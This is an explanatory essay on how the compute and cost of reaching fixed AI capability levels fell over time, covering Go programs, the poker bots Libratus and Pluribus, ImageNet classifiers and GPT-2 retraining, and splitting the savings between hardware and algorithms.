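Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Positions are also harder to judge. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but nobody had found a quick and reliable way to tell who was ahead in the middle of a Go game. The best earlier programs played many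 fast, partly random games from a position to the end and counted the wins, which brought them to the level of strong amateurs.

AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues built at Google's AI company DeepMind, used two neural networks. A *policy network* estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, and a *value network* estimated who would win. The program searched by repeatedly following the move with the highest value of

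Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. After 100 visits, with c set to 1, an untried move with a probability of 50% gets a bonus of 5, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.01. Results range from −1 to 1, so the search spends almost no time on the less likely move.

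The value network saved even more work. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as playing out games with a strong policy network, but took 15,000 times less computation. These savings depended on training that DeepMind did beforehand. The first policy network took about three weeks to train on 50 graphics processing units (GPUs), using positions from human games. The value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself.

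### From 176 GPUs to one

| Date | Program | Hardware during play | Result against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | Beat top players 60–0 online |
| March 2018 | AQ | One GTX 970 graphics card | Beat Hajin Lee in one game |
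| April 2018 | ELF OpenGo | One V100 GPU | Beat four of the world's top 30 players 14–0 |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. The TPU counts come from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Other accounts of the Lee Sedol match list 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs instead, but DeepMind's own figure is the better evidence. The four TPUs for Master are what DeepMind used when it later tested the program. Andy Okun, reporting from Master's match against the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017, wrote that it ran on a single machine and needed a tenth of the computation used against Lee Sedol. (He gives one TPU, not four.)

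Adding hardware had never helped AlphaGo very much. The 2015 program also had a single-machine version with 48 processors and 8 GPUs. The large version used 22 times as many GPUs and won 77% of games against it. That is a lead of about 210 Elo points, or about 47 points for each doubling of the number of GPUs.

Better networks helped far more. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 TPUs to that version's 48. DeepMind traced over 600 rating points of the improvement to a newer type of network and about another 600 to merging the policy and value networks into one. The fully trained Zero still had a rating of 3,055 when it did no search and played whichever move its network gave the highest probability. The 2015 AlphaGo was rated 3,144 on the same scale, with 176 GPUs and a full search.

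Training took far more computation than play. In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 150 moves, one machine would need about nine years to play them all, so DeepMind must have run the equivalent of more than a thousand machines at once.

### When a home computer caught up

A home computer with one graphics card reached professional level in the spring of 2018, although the evidence for the exact month is patchy. On 3 March the free program AQ beat Hajin Lee, a 4-dan professional, using an Intel i5 processor and a single GTX 970, according to *Hajin Lee (Haylee) 4p vs. AQ, Sat. 2018-03-03 23:00 UTC* (2018), a thread on a Go forum. The GTX 970 had been on sale since 2014, before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so the hardware was available before the program, as with chess on old PCs.

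One game is weak evidence. In April Zhao Baolong, a 2-dan professional, played Leela Zero, another free program, on consumer hardware. A poster in *Zhao Baolong 2p played Leela Zero* (2018) summarised Zhao's view as a 2% chance of winning. That second-hand impression would put the program almost 680 Elo points ahead of him. Leela Zero had also played Hajin Lee in March, but on four GTX 1080 cards. A forum member estimated in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS* that one mid-range GTX 1060 could match that machine by taking about 100 seconds a move.

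ELF OpenGo, Facebook's free reimplementation of DeepMind's method, has the best record against humans. Facebook (2018) reported 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players. The program ran on one GPU and had 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time. Facebook later gave the final score as 20–0. A player who is 315 Elo points stronger than an opponent wins about 86% of games, and would win 20 in a row only about one time in 20. ELF was therefore probably at least 315 points stronger than these players.

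But according to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, the GPU was a V100, which is a data-centre card. If a home card ran at a tenth of the speed, ELF would lose about 156 points, at AlphaGo's 47 points per doubling. Its remaining lead of roughly 160 points would still give it an expected score of 72% against top professionals. This estimate is rough because it borrows the 47 points from a different program, but it suggests that anyone with a good gaming card could have had a superhuman opponent once Facebook released the network on 2 May 2018.

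The lag in Go depends on which event it is measured from. AQ beat Hajin Lee 2 years and 5 months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and ELF was released 2 years and 2 months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In chess, the move from Deep Blue to an ordinary PC took about nine years.

### What made training cheaper

Facebook's network was free, but few others could have trained one like it. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes training on 2,000 GPUs for nine days and calls the thousands of TPUs behind DeepMind's programs out of reach for most researchers. The Leela Zero project relied instead on volunteers who donated time on their own graphics cards, and its training continued for years.

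Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, directly reduced the computation needed for training. His program KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. He puts ELF's training at about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much. Both programs trained on the same model of GPU, so the saving did not come from faster chips.

The figure of 74 GPU-years assumes that ELF trained for 13 or 14 days. With the nine days given in Facebook's paper, the total would be 49 GPU-years and the reduction about 35-fold. Wu also estimated how many times each program ran its network during self-play, adjusting for the network's size. That comparison also gives a reduction of about 50-fold, so his headline number doesn't depend on the disputed length of the run.

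To see how much each technique helped, Wu removed one at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days, and estimated how much extra training it needed to match the full version's strength.

| Technique | What it does | Training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also learns to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 times |
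| Global pooling | Parts of the network that see only a small area also get a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The program gets some facts ready-made, such as which stones the opponent can capture by force | 1.55 times |
| Playout cap randomization | The program searches deeply on a random quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37 times |
| Auxiliary policy target | The network also learns to predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
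| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | The search must try some unlikely moves, but the failed attempts stay out of the training data | 1.25 times |

The ownership target works because a game's result alone gives only one piece of information about who was winning. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which corner, but a prediction of who will own each point on the board does.

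KataGo's network needs many finished games to learn to judge positions, but it learns to choose moves from longer searches, which slow each game down. With playout cap randomization, KataGo plays most moves after a quick search so that it finishes more games, and it learns move choice only from the longer searches.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, which is 56% of a 50-fold saving on a log scale. The four techniques that could apply to other games account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go account for 2.6. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that even the general techniques may not carry over to chess, which may need a different balance between finishing games and searching positions.

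That leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu thinks the short test runs understate the techniques' benefit, since several were still becoming more useful when he stopped, and he attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. The search settings may matter too. KataGo averaged 225 search steps a move at first and 400 later, while ELF used 1,600, and Wu's tests with a fixed number of steps went no higher than 600. KataGo also began with a network that needed about one twenty-fourth as much computation to run as its final one. None of the six tests measures either saving. Removing techniques one at a time also has the problem of order described earlier for hardware and software, because each factor shows what a technique adds when the other five are already there.

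Wu estimates that KataGo was also about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. This is probably an underestimate, since he didn't count the computation needed to generate the ELF games that Leela Zero used.

The compute needed to reach ELF's level had fallen about 50-fold, but the KataGo project went on training to reach a higher level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, almost 30 times as much as the first run.

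### Free networks

A Go player with a single V100 would have needed 74 years to train ELF, or 1.4 years to train KataGo. Players instead downloaded a finished network and paid only for a graphics card and electricity.

Facebook gave away its network, 20 million training games and a Windows version for players to practise with. Wu put KataGo's code and networks online, and the Chinese company Tencent released a trained network for its program PhoenixGo, as *Learning to Play* (2026) records. The news site Sixth Tone reported that many tournaments had stopped holding preliminary rounds online because players at home could cheat with a program.

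So the short lag in Go depended on a few organisations and many volunteers choosing to pay for training and share the result. If only DeepMind had trained a strong network, and had not shared it, players would have had to wait until someone else could afford to train one. KataGo's more efficient training would have shortened that wait, but it came too late to explain why home computers caught up in 2018. It changed who could make a superhuman program. Wu adds that several people had already trained programs from scratch to strong amateur level in days on single GPUs.

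Attackers can also practise on a free network. *Adversarial Policies* targeted KataGo because it was the strongest program available to the public, and trained another program specifically to beat it. That program won by finding positions that KataGo misjudges and that ordinary opponents rarely reach. Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that new defences stopped the known attacks but not freshly trained ones. Even without a deliberate attack, ELF and Leela Zero sometimes lost games by misreading a ladder, a long forced capture that human beginners learn early. The lag of a little over two years therefore refers to average strength against players who aren't looking for such weaknesses. Nobody has shown that any computer, including a home computer, plays Go reliably against an opponent who is looking for them.

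### Libratus and Pluribus

Poker comes closer than Go to a test of algorithms alone, because the same two researchers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, built two programs two years apart. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents at the table | 1 | 5 |
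| Preparation | About 15 million core-hours over two months | 12,400 core-hours over eight days |
| Cost of preparation at 2019 cloud prices | About $174,000 | $144 |
| Hardware during play | 50 supercomputer nodes, 1,400 cores | One node, 28 cores |

A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. Brown and Sandholm give the $144 figure in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, using the rate for spare cloud capacity. The $174,000 figure applies the same rate to Libratus, using a core-hour figure from Carnegie Mellon University. The number of nodes comes from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*.

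Pluribus used about 1/1,200 as many core-hours as Libratus for preparation and 1/50 as many cores for play. Better hardware can explain very little of this. If the price of computing had halved in those two years, that would account for about a tenth of the fall in preparation cost on a log scale. Hardware may explain none of the reduction for play, because Libratus's nodes and the machine Pluribus used had 28 cores each, so the chips were probably the same model.

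### Searching without seeing the cards

Both programs prepared a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the entire game. Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it worked out how much better or worse every other action would have been, and added the difference to that action's running total, called *regret*. It then chose actions with high regret more often. To keep the blueprint small, it treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time.

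During a real hand, the program refines the blueprint by searching. It can't just stop after some number of moves and put a value on the position, as a chess program can, because in poker that value depends on how the player would have acted with other cards and on what the opponents can infer from that.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player chooses in secret. Her search stops after her move, and she assumes that the opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But the opponent would notice and always play paper.

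Libratus avoided this by searching only late in the hand, when it could search to the end. Until then, it had to rely on what it had computed in advance. DeepStack, another two-player program, could stop its searches early, but it first had to solve huge numbers of practice situations to learn what positions were worth.

Pluribus used *depth-limited search*, which stops before the end of the hand. At that point, the search lets each remaining player choose among four ways of playing the rest, rather than assigning the position a single value. The four are the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus's plan is too predictable, an opponent will exploit it by choosing one of these.

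In rock-paper-scissors the corresponding choices would be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, her average result is *p* − *s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. These results add up to zero, so the worst of them is below zero unless all three are zero, which happens only when *r* = *p* = *s*. A search that allows for the worst case therefore finds the balanced strategy by considering only three replies.

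Because Pluribus could search from early in a hand, its blueprint could be coarse. Pluribus followed the blueprint mainly in the first of the four betting rounds and searched in the others. Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds, but it still played about twice as fast as professionals usually do.

Besides using depth-limited search, Pluribus gave less weight to its earliest practice hands, when it was still playing badly. After 1,000 rounds of practice, the first round would carry a weight of about 1 in 500,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under the older method. Pluribus also usually skipped actions that had done very badly so far. Unlike Wu, Brown and Sandholm didn't remove these changes one by one, so we can't tell how much of the 1,200-fold saving came from the search. Libratus might also have won with less preparation than it got, in which case some of the saving didn't come from better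 algorithms.

### How good was Pluribus?

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, took turns playing Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind is $100. The standard error was 25 thousandths, even after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028, which means a program with no advantage would do at least this well about 3% of the time.

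That evidence is respectable but not overwhelming, because the usual 95% range, about −1 to 97, just includes zero. The published p-value comes from a one-sided test of whether the program was better, which makes a low p-value easier to get. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost by 32 thousandths on average, with a p-value of 0.014. For one of the two, Chris Ferguson, the loss was not statistically significant on its own.

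The evidence for Libratus was stronger. In their 2018 paper on it, Brown and Sandholm reported a win of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The two margins aren't comparable as measures of skill, since the games differ. The two-player game has a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and Libratus was designed to approximate it. With six players no such guarantee exists, and the only test is whether the program wins. So the 1,200-fold saving doesn't measure how much the cost of a fixed level of play fell. Pluribus played a game with more players and more hidden cards, which suggests that the saving at a fixed level would have been even larger, but Brown and Sandholm didn't publish a cheap version of Libratus to check.

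Pluribus also never reached home computers. It needed just under 128 GB of memory, and the supercomputing centre described the machine it ran on as more powerful than an ordinary PC. The parts were still affordable. *Let's Read*, a forum post about the paper, priced the two processors at $500 each and the memory at $750. But Brown and Sandholm did not release the code, because people play poker for money and the two judged the risk greater than the benefit. They published only an outline of the main algorithms. Anyone who wanted Pluribus at home would have had to rebuild it, which would have cost perhaps $144 in computing and a good deal more in programming.

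## Image recognition: training and running a classifier of fixed accuracy

The two poker programs played different games, so their costs are hard to compare. The comparison is easier in image recognition, because for most of a decade researchers trained programs on the same photographs and scored them on the same test.

The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A *classifier* is a program that sorts images into categories. The competition scored classifiers by *top-5 error*, the share of images for which none of the program's five best guesses was correct. *Top-1* accuracy counts only the first guess. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky,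 Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, cut it to 16.4%. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers ended the competition.

### The human reference

The usual figure for human error, 5.1%, comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University, calls it "a very rough baseline". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an error of 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. A second annotator labelled 258 images and got 12.0% wrong.

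The human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so chance alone gives it a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a classifier with an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure, but the difference of 0.16 points is much smaller than that margin. The researchers also warned that their result didn't show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general. The human annotator had mostly confused similar categories, such as some of the 120 dog breeds, or not known that a category existed.

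When machines caught up therefore depends on which person they are compared with. GoogLeNet made far fewer errors than the second annotator in 2014. Combining the two annotators' best answers on a shared set of 204 images gives an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, and no competition winner got below that until 2017.

The labels are imperfect too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a check of 20,000 test images that found more than one valid label for roughly 20% of them. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, but only one of these counts as the correct label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the organisers chose the top-5 rule, which is more forgiving than top-1, partly for this reason. With these reservations, the human reference used here is 94.9% top-5 accuracy. The main studies of cost fix accuracy at lower levels,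 79.1% and about 93%.

### Training to AlexNet's accuracy

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they trained AlexNet and 15 later networks from public code, and recorded the compute each had used when it reached AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. The compute is a product:

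training operations = passes through the images × number of images × operations per image × 3

The 3 is there because learning from an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, and 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3 is about 2.7 × 10¹⁷. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per image, or about 6 × 10¹⁵. The ratio is 44. (Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's total at 4.7 × 10¹⁷, probably because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.)

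A 44-fold fall in training compute over seven years is 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. They compare this with the original version of Moore's law, in which hardware efficiency doubles every two years, a factor of 11 over the same period. If the price of an operation had fallen at that pace, training to AlexNet's accuracy would have become about 480 times cheaper, with algorithms accounting for 61% of the fall on a log scale and hardware for 39%.

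EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet and half as many operations per image. The fewer passes therefore account for 82% of the reduction in training computation, measured on a log scale, but they don't reduce the computation needed to run a network that someone downloads already trained.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to several techniques, though they didn't measure each one separately:

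- Batch normalization rescales the values passing between layers, which makes training more stable. In earlier work it had cut the operations needed to match a network called Inception 14-fold.
- Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn the difference.
- Sparse designs leave out many of the connections between one layer and the next. GoogLeNet, which had sparsity as its main inspiration, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet.
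- With architecture search, a program looks for good network designs in place of a researcher. EfficientNet-b0 used this method and needed 1.8 times less compute than the next best network.
- Choosing a suitable size also helped. Scaling down ResNet-50, a large 2015 network, made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

The factor of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the networks adjusted during training, which often made the newer ones look two to four times as efficient. They don't count the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design.

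But they think 44 is more likely to be too low than too high. They did little to tune the newer networks for AlexNet's accuracy, whereas AlexNet's designers had tuned for that. The comparison also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, which might have needed vastly more to match its accuracy.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu took a different approach two years later. Instead of retraining networks, they fitted a formula to the published results of about a hundred. Such formulas, called *scaling laws*, usually predict performance from compute and data alone. This one also includes the year, so that it can capture better methods:

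accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Accuracy here is top-1. Compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, even unlimited compute can't make up for too little data. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, compared with an actual top-1 accuracy of about 63%.

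The halving time follows from the second line. Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107. A year of better methods therefore equals about 1.5 doublings of compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every 8 months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many resampled versions of their data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

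Over seven years, a halving every 8.95 months amounts to a saving of about 670-fold, but that interval allows anything from 10-fold to 13 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold lies inside this range, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but their headline halving times of 9 and 16 months would lead to very different forecasts.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, the averages over all orders described earlier, to divide the credit. Their published coefficients can be applied to a hypothetical 2015 network with five times AlexNet's compute and the same data, roughly like ResNet-50. Changing the year first, which represents better methods, raises the predicted accuracy from 60.7% to 68.8%, and adding the compute then raises it to 72.0%. In the other order, compute raises it to 64.8% and better methods raise it to 72.0%. Better methods contribute 8.1 points in the first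 order and 7.2 in the second, while compute contributes 3.2 and 4.1. On average, methods account for 67% of the gain and compute for 33%, close to the 65% and 35% that Erdil and Besiroglu report for ResNet-50.

Their shares depend a good deal on which networks they compare. BiT-L and ViT-e are much larger networks that were also trained on far more images.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
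|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, summarises the result as an average split of about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and larger budgets for compute and data mattered more later.

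These percentages divide a rise in accuracy among its causes, so they don't measure how much of the fall in the cost of matching AlexNet's accuracy came from cheaper hardware.

Over 75% of the algorithmic progress came from better use of compute, and the rest came from better use of data. Consistent with this, the yearly gain in D in the formula is 0.019, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher in 2022 could reach AlexNet's accuracy with much less computation than in 2012, but perhaps not with many fewer photographs. Ho and colleagues later applied the same method to language models.

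The formula assumes that a year of progress multiplies small and large compute budgets by the same factor. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment that casts doubt on this. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, added modern techniques, and cut its error by more than half with no extra data or compute. But when he tried an equally small version of the vision transformer, the design behind ViT-e, it did badly. Christiano drew the same distinction for chess, between ideas that help on any machine and those that help only on a big one.

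### When a single threshold misleads

Erdil and Besiroglu preferred a formula because, as described earlier, the measured pace of progress depends on the accuracy an analyst holds fixed. They estimated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Top-1 accuracy held fixed | Halving time of compute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
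| 88% | 0.7 months |

The slowest and fastest differ more than elevenfold, but nearly all of that difference comes from the last row. Between 60% and 80% the choice hardly matters. Hernandez and Brown likewise found similar halving times for AlexNet's accuracy and for ResNet-50's, 16 and 17 months. (Their figures for ResNet-50, a tenfold fall in four years, actually work out at 14 months.)

A halving every three weeks at 88% is too fast to be a believable pace for research. It mostly reflects how hard that threshold is for the old methods, though label problems probably contribute. If a fifth of the test images have several valid labels, a classifier that scores 88% on its first guess must often have picked the label that the original annotators happened to choose. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tried to repair the test. It kept any label that all its models agreed with, but still had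 to send 24,889 of the 50,000 images to human reviewers, five for each task. As in chess, the lower thresholds are better evidence of how an old skill spreads.

### The dollar cost of training to 93%

Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* competition instead ranked teams by how much they paid to rent machines to train a classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy, about two points below the human reference.

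| Date | Cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,112.64 | 8 K80 GPUs |
| January 2018 | $358.22 | 8 V100 GPUs on Amazon's cloud |
| April 2018 | $72.40 | The same type of Amazon machine |
| April 2018 | $49.30 | A Google TPU |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | A Google TPU |
| August 2019 | $19.00 | 4 GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | One machine on Alibaba's cloud |

The first figure comes from *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018). DAWNBench closed in March 2020, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (AI Index, 2022) extends the series to $4.59 in 2021, apparently with data from a successor competition, MLPerf. The report gives the whole fall as 223-fold, although its own two prices give 242-fold. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post by Heim and Pilz for the Centre for the Governance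 of AI, rounds this to a drop from over $1,000 to $5. It attributes the drop to hardware price-performance that doubles about every two years and algorithms that halve the compute every nine months.

Over four years, those trends would make training 4 times cheaper through hardware and 40 times cheaper through algorithms, or about 160 times together, which is fairly close to the actual 242. On a log scale, hardware would account for 25% of the actual fall, algorithms for 67%, and something else for the remaining 7%. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) supports the hardware figure, since its estimated 30% annual drop in costs also comes to about 4-fold over four years.

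But the close match is partly luck, because the cost didn't fall steadily. It fell 88-fold in roughly a year, between the first entries and September 2018, whereas the two trends together would have cut it less than 4-fold. From then until 2021 it fell only another 2.7-fold, which cheaper hardware alone could explain.

New network designs contributed little to the early drop. Nearly all the leading entries used ResNet-50, which dates from 2015. The exception, a design Google found by architecture search, was 1.19 times cheaper than ResNet-50 on the same hardware. Training the same network better on the same machine saved much more. In January 2018 a team paid $358.22 to train ResNet-50 on an Amazon machine with eight V100s. Three months later a team from fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, did it for $72.40 on the same type of machine, a 4.9-fold saving. Petrik attributes its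 result to starting with small versions of the images and enlarging them as training went on. Google made its training 1.4 times faster just by moving to the next version of its software.

In the first year, costs fell mostly because teams improved their software and training methods, which they did quickly once they had a price to compete on. Petrik describes the first entries as reasonably well optimised, but the speed of the drop suggests that they still had a lot of room for improvement. The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. Hernandez and Brown begin with a different original entry that cost $2,323, more than twice as much.

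Hardware's share also depends on whether the gain from using shorter numbers counts as hardware progress. Chips can multiply 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit numbers if their designers provide for it, and Pilz and colleagues report that such specialisation raised price-performance by up to a further factor of ten. Counting all of that gain as hardware would raise hardware's log share of the 242-fold fall from 25% to as much as 67%. But the faster chips make training cheaper only if programmers find a way to train accurately with less precise numbers. The gain needs both changes, like the joint factor in the invented example at the start, and the DAWNBench prices can't be used to separate their effects.

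The August 2019 entry used consumer gaming cards. By then, an enthusiast with four such cards could train a classifier to 93% accuracy, less than four years after ResNet-50 appeared.

### Running a classifier

Running a trained classifier takes far less computation than training it. On a machine that sustained a trillion operations a second, training AlexNet would take about three days, by Hernandez and Brown's count, while classifying one photograph would take less than a thousandth of a second.

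| Network | Year | Billion operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 79% top-5, 63% top-1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 90% top-5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 3.86 | 93% top-5 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 0.57 | 71% top-1 |
| MobileNet v2 | 2018 | 0.33 | 72% top-1 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | About 93% top-5 |

At first, more accurate classifiers needed more computation to run. ResNet-50 used five times as many operations per image as AlexNet. Researchers then designed networks for phones, such as MobileNet, which beat AlexNet with fewer operations. Three and a half years after ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 matched its accuracy with a tenth of the operations, a halving every 13 months. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet, another small network, matched its accuracy with an eighteenth of the operations. Hernandez and Brown concluded that the computation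 needed for training and for running may fall at similar rates, though they had only these two comparisons for running.

Classifying one image takes little hardware. In April 2018 Intel ran ResNet-50 without a graphics card, and Stanford DAWN's DAWNBench results list a delay of 17 milliseconds on a small Amazon machine with the equivalent of about four processor cores. A machine with 36 cores took 10 milliseconds, so nine times the cores made it less than twice as fast. The small machine classified 10,000 images for about two cents. A good desktop computer of the time could therefore have classified dozens of images a second at 93% accuracy.

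A phone a tenth as fast as those four cores would have taken about 0.17 seconds to classify an image with ResNet-50. If delay fell in proportion to the number of operations, EfficientNet-b0 would have taken about 0.02 seconds, fast enough to keep up with video. Real delays are often longer than these estimates because the processor also has to wait for data from memory.

EfficientNet-b0 falls about two points short of the human reference level of 94.9%. If closing that gap took ten times as many operations, which is probably an overestimate, the larger network would need about as many as ResNet-50, and the phone would still classify an image in about 0.17 seconds. On this rough estimate, a phone could run a classifier at the human reference level by 2019, about four years after *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*.

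The lag may have been much shorter for a user willing to wait longer for each image. Even if the record-setting classifier of February 2015 took 100 times as many operations as ResNet-50, the same phone would have classified an image in 17 seconds, if the network fitted in its memory. These dates are estimates from operation counts rather than timings on real phones, and they mark when a phone was fast enough to run such a classifier, not when a company first shipped one.

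Speed no longer prevents phones from running classifiers of this kind. At about two operations per parameter, a language model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations to produce a token. A phone that can run such a model at reading speed can classify images at the human reference level many times a second.

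## Training a language model to a fixed level

The closest equivalent of DAWNBench for language models is a contest to match GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, in as little computer time as possible.

### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2 has about 1.6 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, estimates that it cost about $43,000 to train, based on renting 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for a week at the price then of $8 an hour each. He has since trained comparable models with two programs of his own, llm.c and nanochat.

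| Date | Program | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 | $256 | about $43,000 |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 GPUs | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs | 3.04 | about $24 | about $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs | 2.02 | about $24 | about $48 |

The 2024 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The 2026 figures come from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a software project whose page lists each new record.

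In the nanochat contest, a model matches GPT-2 if it scores above GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, including multiple-choice science questions. That level is fixed, but it is far below expert level, and Karpathy compares talking to such a model to talking to a kindergartener. The llm.c run aimed to reproduce GPT-2 itself, so its target wasn't exactly the same.

The cost of training a language model to a fixed level fell about 900-fold between 2019 and March 2026, or 2.6-fold a year. Working out how much of that fall came from better hardware requires the price per operation, because machines differ in how much work they do in an hour. Tom's Hardware instead used the hourly price, which fell by almost 90%, from $256 to $28, and attributed most of the fall up to 2024 to the newer machine.

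The fall in training cost since 2024 is easy to split between hardware prices and training time, because llm.c and nanochat ran on the same kind of machine. Its rental price fell from $28 to about $24 an hour, a factor of 1.17, while the hours needed fell 11.9-fold. On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for 6% of the 14-fold fall in cost and shorter training time for 94%.

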